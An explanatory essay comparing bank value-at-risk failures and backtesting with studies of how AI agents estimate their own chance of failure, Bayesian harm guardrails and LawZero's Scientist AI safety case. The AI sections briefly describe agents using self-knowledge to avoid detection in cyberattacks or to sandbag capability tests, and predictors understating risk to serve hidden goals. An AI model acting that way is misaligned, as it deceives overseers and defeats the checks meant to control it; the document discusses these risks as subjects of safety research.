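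Lehman Brothers had the fewest exceptions of the eight banks in 2007 and went bankrupt in September 2008. *Risk* magazine's *Exceptions to the rule* concludes that exceptions did not predict which banks would fail. Northstar Risk points out that a bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its VaR and its losses, so the number of exceptions stays the same. Regulators can demand more capital when the count reveals an inaccurate VaR, but the count doesn't measure how much risk the bank is taking.

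Before the crisis, the models had erred in the other direction, by overstating risk. Seven of the banks that Northstar Risk studied reported a total of 12 exceptions for 2002 to 2006, while Northstar would have expected 141. VaR therefore did not match the banks' trading results even in calm markets, though investors and supervisors could easily take a long run without exceptions as a sign of prudence.

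O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, had better data because they worked at the Federal Reserve and could use the confidential daily VaRs and trading results of five large US banks. Before June 2007, the banks' average VaRs were roughly twice the level that their losses actually exceeded on 1% of days, and at most of the banks losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 4% of days at three banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two.

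Nearly all the exceptions fell within the crisis, many of them close together. Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks still had an exception rate that did not differ significantly from 1%, so a supervisor who looked only at the total would have found these VaRs well calibrated. The timing matters because a bank can use up its capital in a run of bad days that it would survive if they were spread over several years.

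Fees and interest partly explain the quiet years, because banks included them in reported trading results, where they offset some of the losses. VaR covers only changes in the value of a bank's positions. In the crisis, the main problem was that the banks' VaRs took months to adjust to the new volatility, because their models used one to five years of past prices.

O'Brien and Szerszen also fitted a GARCH model, which gives more weight to recent days, to each bank's past trading results. Although the model used no information about the bank's current holdings, it had about the right number of exceptions before the crisis. During the crisis it had too many, though generally fewer than the bank's own VaR, and they did not cluster. The banks had far more detailed information but used much of it in models that responded slowly.

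### "25-standard deviation moves"

In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, had to explain why one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He said the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators suggested such a move should happen once in 100,000 years.

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how rare large daily losses would be under a normal distribution. A loss of 8 standard deviations would be expected less than once in the history of the universe. A loss of 25 standard deviations would be expected once in 1.3 × 10^135 years, and is about as likely as winning the UK lottery 21 times in a row. They leave investors to decide whether they would rather trust their money to people who are that unlucky or to people who are incompetent.

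Dowd and colleagues' calculation assumes normal returns. A bank might object that real returns have heavier tails, which would make a large difference. Under a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a loss of 25 standard deviations comes about once in 2,000 years, which is rare but not absurd. Dowd and colleagues claim in a footnote that heavier tails make no practical difference, because a probability with a hundred fewer zeros would still be absurdly small. Heavier tails are a weaker explanation for such losses "several days in a row". If days are independent, even this Student-t distribution gives two in succession only about once in a billion years.

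It is much more likely that the model's standard deviation was wrong. If markets that August were five times as volatile as the model assumed, a move it measured as 25 standard deviations was really one of 5. Salmon wrote at the time, in *One Question for David Viniar*, that markets were volatile but nothing outrageously unprecedented was going on.

*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies Bayes' rule to such cases. The rule gives the change in the odds between two explanations when new evidence arrives. The paper's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, whose partners spoke of a "10 sigma" event. The same reasoning applies to Goldman. Suppose an investor starts with odds of a million to one in favor of the normal curve over the Student-t. After a single loss of 25 standard deviations, the odds are more than 10^125 to one against the normal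 curve, because such a loss is far more likely under the Student-t.

Goldman itself gave a better explanation in a report quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007). Goldman blamed a shortage of buyers and deleveraging, in which investors repay their debts by selling assets they bought with borrowed money. A fund's price history contains little information about how many other investors hold the same shares with borrowed money. Yet when the Swiss franc jumped in 2015, Viniar's successor still described it as a move of more than 20 standard deviations, as Kay notes.

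### Leverage, incentives and management

Many people who studied the crisis put less of the blame on the models. When UBS announced its loss for 2008, it said that its balance sheet had been too large and that it had put "too much emphasis on growth" (*UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*). The bank's directors had set ambitious targets for its investment bank, which wanted to catch up with competitors. UBS also lent to all its trading businesses at the same low rates, however they used the money. The CDO desk could borrow at these rates and hold super senior tranches that paid slightly more. The margin was so thin that the desk needed an enormous position to make a worthwhile profit, and UBS's pay system rewarded short-term profits.

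Rating agencies also had a conflict of interest, because the banks that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Moody's earned 44% of its 2006 revenue from rating repackaged debts. US investigators later found a message in which an agency's analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Capital rules also encouraged banks to hold these bonds, because an AAA security required half as much capital as other investment-grade securities.

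Goldman's experience with mortgages supports the argument that management mattered. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) describes how, in December 2006, the bank's VaR, other risk models and daily profit figures began to show slight signs of a problem. Its managers investigated, and the bank avoided much of the damage that others suffered. Goldman used the same general kind of risk measure as its competitors, so a bank with imperfect models could still notice trouble if its managers paid attention to small signs.

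But at UBS the models and the incentives are harder to separate. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses, or that risk controllers had deliberately ignored them. Both groups believed the bank was well protected. Management had felt able to charge every business the same rate for funds because it trusted the risk controls to catch anything dangerous. The thin margin on super senior tranches looked like a profit only because the estimated risk was close to zero. The desk wanted a large position because it was under pressure to grow, and the faulty estimate made that position seem safe, which is why few people objected.

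### Five faults in an estimate

The failures of 2007 and 2008 fall into five types, which call for different remedies.

| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| Risk left out of scope | UBS's key risk reports omitted about $50 billion of super senior tranches, and positions with partial hedges counted as zero. |
| History too short | UBS's VaR used five years of growth, and Fitch's mortgage model assumed that house prices would keep rising. |
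| Dependence misjudged | Mortgages in different pools defaulted together, and bond insurers weakened along with the bonds they had insured. |
| Liquidity assumed | UBS expected to sell its AAA securities within a month, and Goldman's fund lost money when too many investors sold at once. |
| Borrowed ratings trusted | UBS relied on AAA grades without examining how a CDO's senior tranche could lose money. |

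Better statistical methods help most with dependence and short histories, but even there they have limits. UBS could not have used twenty years of subprime CDO prices, because the market was not that old. No change to the VaR formula would have added a position that the bank had left out of the model. Someone had to find the omission by comparing the risks in the model with the bank's holdings.

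## How AI systems estimate their own chance of failure or harm

An AI agent will usually give a number when a user asks how likely it is to complete a task. Researchers have compared thousands of these estimates with the agents' actual results. Another approach uses competing theories about the situation, rather than the agent's answer, to calculate the probability of harm. Work on this approach is mostly mathematical, with one small experiment.

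### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent gives each of 100 tasks a 30% chance of success and completes 30 of them. Its calibration is perfect, but its user can't tell from the estimates which tasks will fail. The agent has no discrimination, which is the ability to give a higher probability of failure to the cases that fail than to those that don't. If it had instead given a 99% chance of success to the 30 tasks it completed and a 90% chance to the 70 it failed, its discrimination would have been perfect, but its calibration would have been terrible because it failed every task to which it gave a 90% chance.

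Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To measure calibration, they can compare the average estimate with the success rate. They can also sort the estimates into bands, such as 70% to 80%, find the gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each band, and average these gaps to get the expected calibration error.

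Anyone with a record of past results can correct poor calibration by rescaling the estimated chances of failure, but rescaling can't help a user predict which tasks will fail if the original estimates were no higher for those tasks than for the others.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models from late 2025 the same 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it, and after reading the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). It could read files but not run the code.

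| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

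All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini solved 22% of the tasks, but its average estimate of its chance of success was 77%, even when it could see the finished patch. The models mostly erred by overestimating. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures, and reading the patch did not help. In all three models the AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it, although the differences are too small to be statistically reliable with 100 tasks. A plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one example, the patch for a web browser's dark mode failed. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, when the main concern was a setting that the agent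 could not look up, and rose to 82% after the reviewer read the patch.

Average estimates fell during the work. Claude's fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which was below its success rate. The estimates fell by similar amounts on tasks the agents went on to solve and on tasks they failed, so the drop does not show growing realism, though a user might read it that way. Claude's fell slightly more on the tasks it solved. Only Gemini's discrimination improved, from 0.49 to 0.64.

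The researchers also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. In one case, the ordinary review gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. When told to look for bugs, the agent found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and it estimated 25%. That patch also failed. On average, the instruction lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points and roughly doubled the cost of a review.

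For GPT-5.2-Codex, the estimates fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so the search improved calibration without improving discrimination. Simply rescaling the original estimates reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after the search. With Gemini and Claude, estimates fell more on bad patches than on good ones, which suggests that the search found real problems, but neither difference is statistically significant.

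Agreement among several models is weak evidence that their predictions are correct. Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models agreed in 87% of cases when predicting, before the work, whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The AI models shared errors, as VaR models do when analysts fit them to the same price history.

These figures may overstate how overconfident coding agents are in ordinary use, where they can usually test their work. But some actions, such as deleting a live database, cannot be tried out first, and an agent considering one is in a position more like that of these reviewers.

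### What overconfidence does to decisions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), an earlier study, covered more models and examined how they used their estimates. In its first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. All were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail (discrimination). Newer and larger models generally did no better. Claude models were a partial exception, as their calibration and discrimination improved with general ability, but most of them still had worse discrimination than several Llama and GPT models.

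The second experiment attached money to the estimates. Each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and could accept or decline each. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every offer. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

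If p is the chance of success, accepting an offer is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average. If a model estimates p at 70%, accepting is reasonable because the expected gain is 40 cents. But if p is really 50%, the average gain is zero. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested made approximately rational decisions given its estimates, but the decisions were poor because the estimates were too high.

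The models could see their earlier results, but some changed their behavior more than others. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many offers, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose. It had not become better at telling easier tasks from harder ones. It could already do that to some extent, but the ability was of no use while it accepted almost everything. More capable models tended to learn more from their results, with exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than all the Sonnet models. Even after repeated failures, every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%.

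In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer programming tasks and gave a new estimate after each tool use. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better than the others in calibration or discrimination.

The Sonnet models' estimates rose, whereas Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fall. The studies used different models and tasks, and in the later one a separate agent reviewed the work. So there is no general rule yet about whether an agent's confidence will rise or fall during a task.

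### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Since prompting has mixed effects, developers could instead train agents to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, mainly in ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent acts through text commands. At every step the agent stated its confidence, c, that the attempt would eventually succeed. After the attempt ended, the training program rewarded each statement by a formula based on the Brier score:

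reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

Suppose an agent states a probability p that its attempt succeeded and receives a reward of 1 − (p − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. If the true probability is 20%, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, while stating 80% gives 0.48.

Training reduced the expected calibration error over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeded. Before training, its average confidence was 47.5%, although only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. After training, its average confidence was between 8% and 16%. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but its estimates would not have distinguished successful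 attempts from failed ones.

Discrimination also improved, though by less. For the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Improving the estimates did not make the agent worse at the tasks, as its success rate stayed at about 20%.

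A good AUROC can come from trivial cues. In a separate test on recorded attempts, Hathidara predicted success from only the step number and the length of the agent's output. In ALFWorld this gave an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the trained agent's 0.68. The early steps of live attempts are a fairer test, because the step number is almost useless for predicting success there.

Six attempts at each task also made it possible to test two abilities separately. In ALFWorld, the trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail, often from the first step of an attempt, but not detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text games, it did get somewhat better at telling attempts apart, but only early in an attempt. An agent like the one in ALFWorld might give users a useful warning that a job is too hard for it, but might not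 notice when it makes a mistake on a job it can usually do.

### From failed tasks to severe harm

Nearly all of these measurements concern ordinary failures, such as a patch that doesn't work and wastes time. The agents in these studies failed so often that researchers had plenty of failures to count. Assessing the risk that an agent will destroy a company's records may require distinguishing a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, and none of the three studies tested estimates that small.

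A low chance of failure does not imply a low chance of harm. An agent can successfully move customer records to a new database but leak them in the process, or it can fail at the first step and harm nobody.

Some of the findings probably carry over to rare disasters. A reviewing agent that passes a plausible but faulty patch could pass a plausible but destructive command in the same way, and other models could agree with it. But the numbers should not be carried over, because an agent that states 77% when the truth is 22% need not be wrong by a similar factor when it puts the chance of a disaster at one in 10,000.

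The training method is less likely to work for rare disasters. In ALFWorld, stating 47.5% when the right figure was 5.7% reduced the average reward by about 0.17. If an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster and estimates it at zero, its average reward falls by only 0.001², or one millionth, which is far too little to guide training. Other scoring formulas penalise the error more heavily, but only if the disaster happens during training. If none does, the agent gets the most reward by moving its estimate towards zero. Historical simulation has the same weakness when the bank's window of past prices contains no crash.

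More accurate self-estimates could also make some agents more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. An agent that can predict which steps will fail can avoid them. They also consider a model that deliberately aims for a low score on a test of its abilities. To hit its target, it has to know which questions it can answer. An overconfident model would score lower than it intended, and testers might notice. They conclude that overconfidence currently limits several such risks, but that calibration could improve quickly.

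### A harm estimate from many theories

A guardrail can estimate harm without asking the acting agent anything. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe one that keeps a list of theories about the world. Each theory gives a probability for the observations so far and a probability that the proposed action will do harm. Bayes' rule turns the theory's prior (its weight before any observations) into its posterior (its weight after them):

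posterior of a theory ∝ prior of the theory × probability of the observations under that theory

Take the agent that wants to delete what it has identified as a test copy of a database. Suppose the guardrail has three theories.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance that deletion does harm |
|---|---|---|
| An unused test copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| A test copy that other programs use | 8% | 5% |
| The live database | 2% | 60% |

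The weighted average chance of harm is 1.7%. But only one theory is true, and if it is the third, the average is far too low. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible. If the guardrail used the highest among all the theories on its list, it would block nearly everything once the list was long enough.

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how plausible a theory must be to be kept. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. In the example, an α of 0.1 keeps only the test-copy theory, and the harm estimate is 0.1%. An α of 0.05 adds the second theory and raises the estimate to 5%. An α of 0.01 also adds the live-database theory and raises the estimate to 60%.

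Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate is an upper bound on the true harm probability, under certain conditions. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) its prior, and δ the acceptable chance that the bound fails. If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

If the true theory has a prior of 1% and a developer wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. A lower prior on the true theory requires a smaller α, so the guardrail has to keep more theories and will block more harmless actions.

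The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If the list leaves out the live database, no evidence can add it, and the harm estimate in the example can never exceed 5%. A bank whose theories in 2006 all had house prices rising would have been in the same position. The developer also can't calculate the right α, because that requires the prior of the true theory and nobody knows which theory is true.

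The paper gives another bound for the case where observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In that case, the guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability, which in the example is the theory that the database is live. The bound holds once there are enough observations, but the proof doesn't establish how many are needed. The researchers call the independence assumption unrealistic.

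They tested both versions on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten features that could be on or off, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, but a reward above a certain level made the machine explode, which ended the game. The guardrail started with equal priors on all 1,024 possible lists.

With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average. With a prior of 1 in 1,024, α would have to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to hold with 95% probability, and the theorem guarantees nothing if α is above about 0.001.

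The researchers also compared the estimates with the true probabilities. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Overall, it still overestimated harm more often than the theorem required, because it tended to overestimate the harm from less dangerous actions. Someone who checked only the overall rate would have missed the underestimates for the dangerous actions, where errors mattered most, just as someone who checked only the banks' total number of exceptions would have missed the clusters of losses in the crisis.

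The list of theories in this game was short and complete, so a computer could check them all. For an agent in the real world, developers would have to approximate the posterior and search for the cautious theory with machine learning, which adds errors that the bound does not cover. Bengio and colleagues also ask how to make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate.

### LawZero's predictor with no stake in the outcome

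LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio helps to lead, wants to build a predictor that could serve as such a guardrail. Its safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a problem like that of a bank that gains from a low VaR. Developers train current models to imitate people and to produce answers that people approve of. This training might give a model goals of its own, and a guardrail built from that model could then understate a risk in order to bring about an outcome that serves those goals.

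The proposed predictor, Scientist AI, differs in two ways. First, its training data separate facts from claims, so "the company said its product is safe" counts as evidence of what the company said and leaves open whether the product is safe. Second, training rewards the predictor only for how close its answers are to the posterior that Bayes' rule would give for a fixed set of data, never for what happens as a result of those answers. The guardrail would then compare the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer, and block the answer if releasing it raises the chance too much.

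Training starts from random settings and could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper defines this as one whose use would raise the chance of the specified harm above a chosen limit, even with the guardrail in place. To bound the chance of this, it sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem is:

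probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines because the theorem assumes that C has a limit. The argument depends mainly on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either one in practice.

For C, they argue that training which ignores consequences would favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental correlation. For R, they argue that a severe harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot seriously harms 100 users, and the guardrail should have intervened 100 times per user. If one predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 errors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

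The paper offers this number only to give a sense of scale, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the number relies on the same multiplication that made senior mortgage tranches look safe. If one predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that made it overlook slow emotional manipulation, that predictor would make all 10,000 errors together, and R would be at least one in 1,000. The researchers reply that a consistent error would conflict with the predictor's other answers, and that training penalises such conflicts. Their argument is plausible for an elaborate deception, but less so for a simple blind spot. They have not shown that R is small for any particular harm.

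In one proposed test of the claim that R is small, developers would train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces the safety case and quotes a LawZero director calling Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The safety case supports a narrower claim. It presents no experiment and no finished method for separating facts from claims in the training data. It does not cover deliberate misuse, malicious inputs, groups of predictors that interact, or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. Before the safety case appeared, the podcast host Wiblin said in his introduction to an interview with Bengio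 that critics doubted the approach would be technically solid in practice and thought it might arrive too late to matter.

The argument also holds only if the ideal posterior is safe when the guardrail uses it. Blocking each risky answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks can add up, as with the agent that took 200 actions. Bengio and colleagues say developers must check or assume this condition for each use.

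The argument also does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Such mistakes were a large part of what went wrong with UBS's AAA tranches. A predictor with no stake in the outcome could have made the same mistake if its data came only from years of growth. *AI Safety* (2026) supports the Scientist AI design but treats the design as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

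## Checking estimates against outcomes by backtesting

Backtesting compares past risk estimates with what happened. Bank supervisors have relied on it since the late 1990s. It gives them a rough but usable check on estimates of the loss a bank should exceed on 1% of trading days, because they can expect two or three such days in a year of trading. Serious failures by an AI agent should be much rarer, so testing the agent's estimates requires far more cases.

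### The Basel zones

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a supervisor counts a bank's exceptions over the latest 250 trading days (about a year) and repeats the count every quarter. Banks calculated their capital from a ten-day VaR, but the test uses a one-day VaR at the 99% level because a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. The number of exceptions puts the bank's model in one of three zones and can raise the multiplier in its capital formula above three.

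| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

Portfolio A has a ten-day VaR of $6.3 million, so its capital charge would be $19 million in the green zone, $21.5 million after five exceptions and $25 million in the red zone. The committee wanted the add-ons to bring a faulty model back to 99% coverage, meaning that losses stay within VaR on 99% of days. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of only 98%. If returns are normally distributed, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so the multiplier has to rise from 3 to about 3.4.

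The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. The next table gives the chance of each kind of mistake if a supervisor rejects every model that reaches a given number of exceptions.

| Cut-off for rejection | Accurate model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
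| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | below 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model with 97% coverage has three times as many exceptions as it should, and with normal returns its VaR is about a fifth too low. A supervisor who rejects models with seven or more exceptions will still accept this one 37.5% of the time. Lowering the cut-off to five reduces that to 12.8%, but the supervisor will then also reject about one in nine accurate models.

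To avoid the add-on in the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. The committee asks banks to document and explain every exception. An exception might come from wrong data about a foreign office's positions, a programming error, a missing risk factor, trades during the day, or bad luck. In the red zone, the add-on is almost automatic. The committee allows leniency only in extraordinary cases, such as a sudden change in markets that produces many exceptions for the same reason.

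The trading results can also mislead because they include fees and profits from trades during the day, which VaR doesn't cover. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) found that most banks tested their models on such results, and that this can lead to faulty models being accepted. The committee had urged banks to also calculate a hypothetical result, the gain or loss they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions.

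### Testing the number and timing of exceptions

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a more formal test of the number of exceptions. If a bank has x exceptions in n days and its VaR should have a probability p of an exception each day, the test statistic is:

LR = 2 × ln[(x/n)^x × (1 − x/n)^(n−x)] − 2 × ln[p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)]

The first logarithm measures how well the observed rate of exceptions fits the record, and the second measures how well the claimed rate fits it. If the claimed rate is right, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With seven exceptions in 250 days and a claimed rate p of 1%, the logarithms are −31.93 and −34.68, so LR is 5.5 and the supervisor rejects the model. With six exceptions, LR is 3.6 and the model passes.

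Kupiec's test can also reject a model for having too few exceptions. A year with none gives an LR of 5.0, above the cut-off of 3.84, even though an accurate model has an 8% chance of such a year. The cut-off is therefore only approximate in samples this small.

Christoffersen's test, which Lopez (1998) explains in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, adds a check on timing by comparing the rate of exceptions on days that follow an exception with the rate on all other days. The analyst again uses the difference between two logarithms, this time to measure how much better two separate rates fit the record than a single rate. Adding the result to Kupiec's LR gives a joint test with a cut-off of 5.99.

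*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) applied both tests to the daily VaRs of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. One bank had three exceptions in 585 days, fewer than the expected six, and passed Kupiec's test. But its timing statistic was 7.1, well above the cut-off of 3.84 for timing alone. Three exceptions give this value if two fall on consecutive days, because the exception rate is then one in three on days after an exception, compared with two in 581 on other days.

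Another of the six banks also had three exceptions, all between August and October 1998, and it easily passed the timing test with a statistic of 0.03. The test as they applied it looks only at consecutive days, so it misses a cluster with gaps of a few days. According to Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, most banks prefer to look at a chart of their exceptions, which gives them more insight than the formal tests. For the period that includes the 2007–2008 crisis, though, the clusters were clear enough that O'Brien and Szerszen could reject independence for all five of their banks, including the four with an acceptable total number of exceptions.

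Kupiec's test and the joint test often miss faulty models with only one year of data. Lopez simulated returns from a GARCH process and tested seven wrong models on samples of 250 days. Kupiec's test rejected them between 5% and 82% of the time, depending on the model, and the joint test between 7% and 92%. For historical simulation, which many banks use, the rates were 23% and 33%. The hardest model to detect was a RiskMetrics-style moving average, but its volatility estimates were close to the true ones, so missing it did little harm.

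### What banks' records showed before 2007

The six banks Berkowitz and O'Brien studied had 16 exceptions, while accurate models would have produced about 36. Fourteen of the 16 came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. The banks' VaRs were mostly too high, but they hardly changed when markets became more volatile.

The losses beyond VaR were large. On its worst day, one bank lost 16.4 times the standard deviation of its daily results, or about sixteen times its VaR for that day. It still passed both tests, because a huge loss counts the same as one just beyond VaR. Lopez suggests that supervisors also score each exception by adding the square of the excess loss. In the simulations, this caught faulty models somewhat more often.

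A simple GARCH model of each bank's past trading results did about as well as the bank's own model. It had 43 exceptions in total, close to the expected 36. Its average VaR was lower at five of the six banks, so those banks could have held less capital. The losses beyond VaR were no larger overall.

Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, studied daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest banks. Over 7,354 trading days, they found two exceptions instead of the expected 74, and they estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%. They attributed this partly to extreme caution and partly to the way banks combined the VaRs of different businesses, which made too little allowance for gains in one offsetting losses in another.

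The Basel test does nothing to discourage such overstatement, because a bank with no exceptions is in the green zone. Manganelli (2001), commenting on Berkowitz and O'Brien's study, names the test's one-sided penalties as another likely cause. The test is meant to deter banks from understating their risk, but overstatement can hide a rise in risk. If a bank's VaR is twice what it should be, the bank's real risk can double without any change in VaR, and the supervisor will see nothing wrong because exceptions will then occur on just 1% of days.

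A model can also have the right number of exceptions and still be of little use from day to day. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, simulate a bank whose expected return, μ, changes at random every day. The actual return varies around μ with a standard deviation of 1. A well-informed model adjusts its VaR to each day's μ, while a simplistic one uses a VaR of 3.29 every day. Both have a 1% chance of an exception on average, and both end up in the green zone about 89% of the time.

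But the chance of a loss beyond the simplistic model's VaR is nearly 10% when μ is −2 and practically zero when μ is 2. Christoffersen's test can't detect this fault either, because exceptions don't cluster when μ changes independently from day to day.

Fissler and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a bank's model with a standard one, using a scoring formula that rewards accurate forecasts. In the strict version, the bank may use its own model only if it scores significantly better. The burden of proof is then on the bank, as it is on a drug company seeking approval for a new medicine.

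A model can fail a backtest that counts losses beyond VaR and still be informative. O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' VaRs were far too high before the crisis but still helped predict how much trading results would swing the next day. In the terms used for AI agents, such a model is poorly calibrated but has some discrimination.

### Why expected shortfall is harder to backtest

Counting exceptions can't test expected shortfall, because expected shortfall depends on how large the losses beyond VaR are. A correct 99% VaR has a 1% chance of an exception each day, whatever the distribution of losses. The expected size of the losses beyond VaR varies with the distribution, and a supervisor sees only a few such losses a year.

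In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved that expected shortfall also lacks a property called elicitability. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring formula gives forecasters their best average score when they state its true value. The mean is elicitable because stating it gives the lowest average squared error. VaR is elicitable too. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of the two must also have that value. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) explains that expected shortfall is not elicitable because it fails this condition.

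Suppose we measure expected shortfall as the average loss over the worst half of cases. Portfolio C always loses $2, while portfolio D loses $4 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of $2. If a trader tosses a coin each morning to choose between them, the trader loses $4 one time in eight, $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the expected shortfall is $2.50.

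If a scoring formula made $2 the best answer for C and for D, it would also make $2 the best answer for the coin toss, because any answer's average score on the coin toss is the average of its scores on C and D. But the true answer for the coin toss is $2.50, so no such formula can exist.

Fissler and Ziegel got around this by scoring VaR and expected shortfall together. The stated VaR determines which losses are in the tail. Expected shortfall is then the mean of those losses, and a formula can score estimates of a mean.

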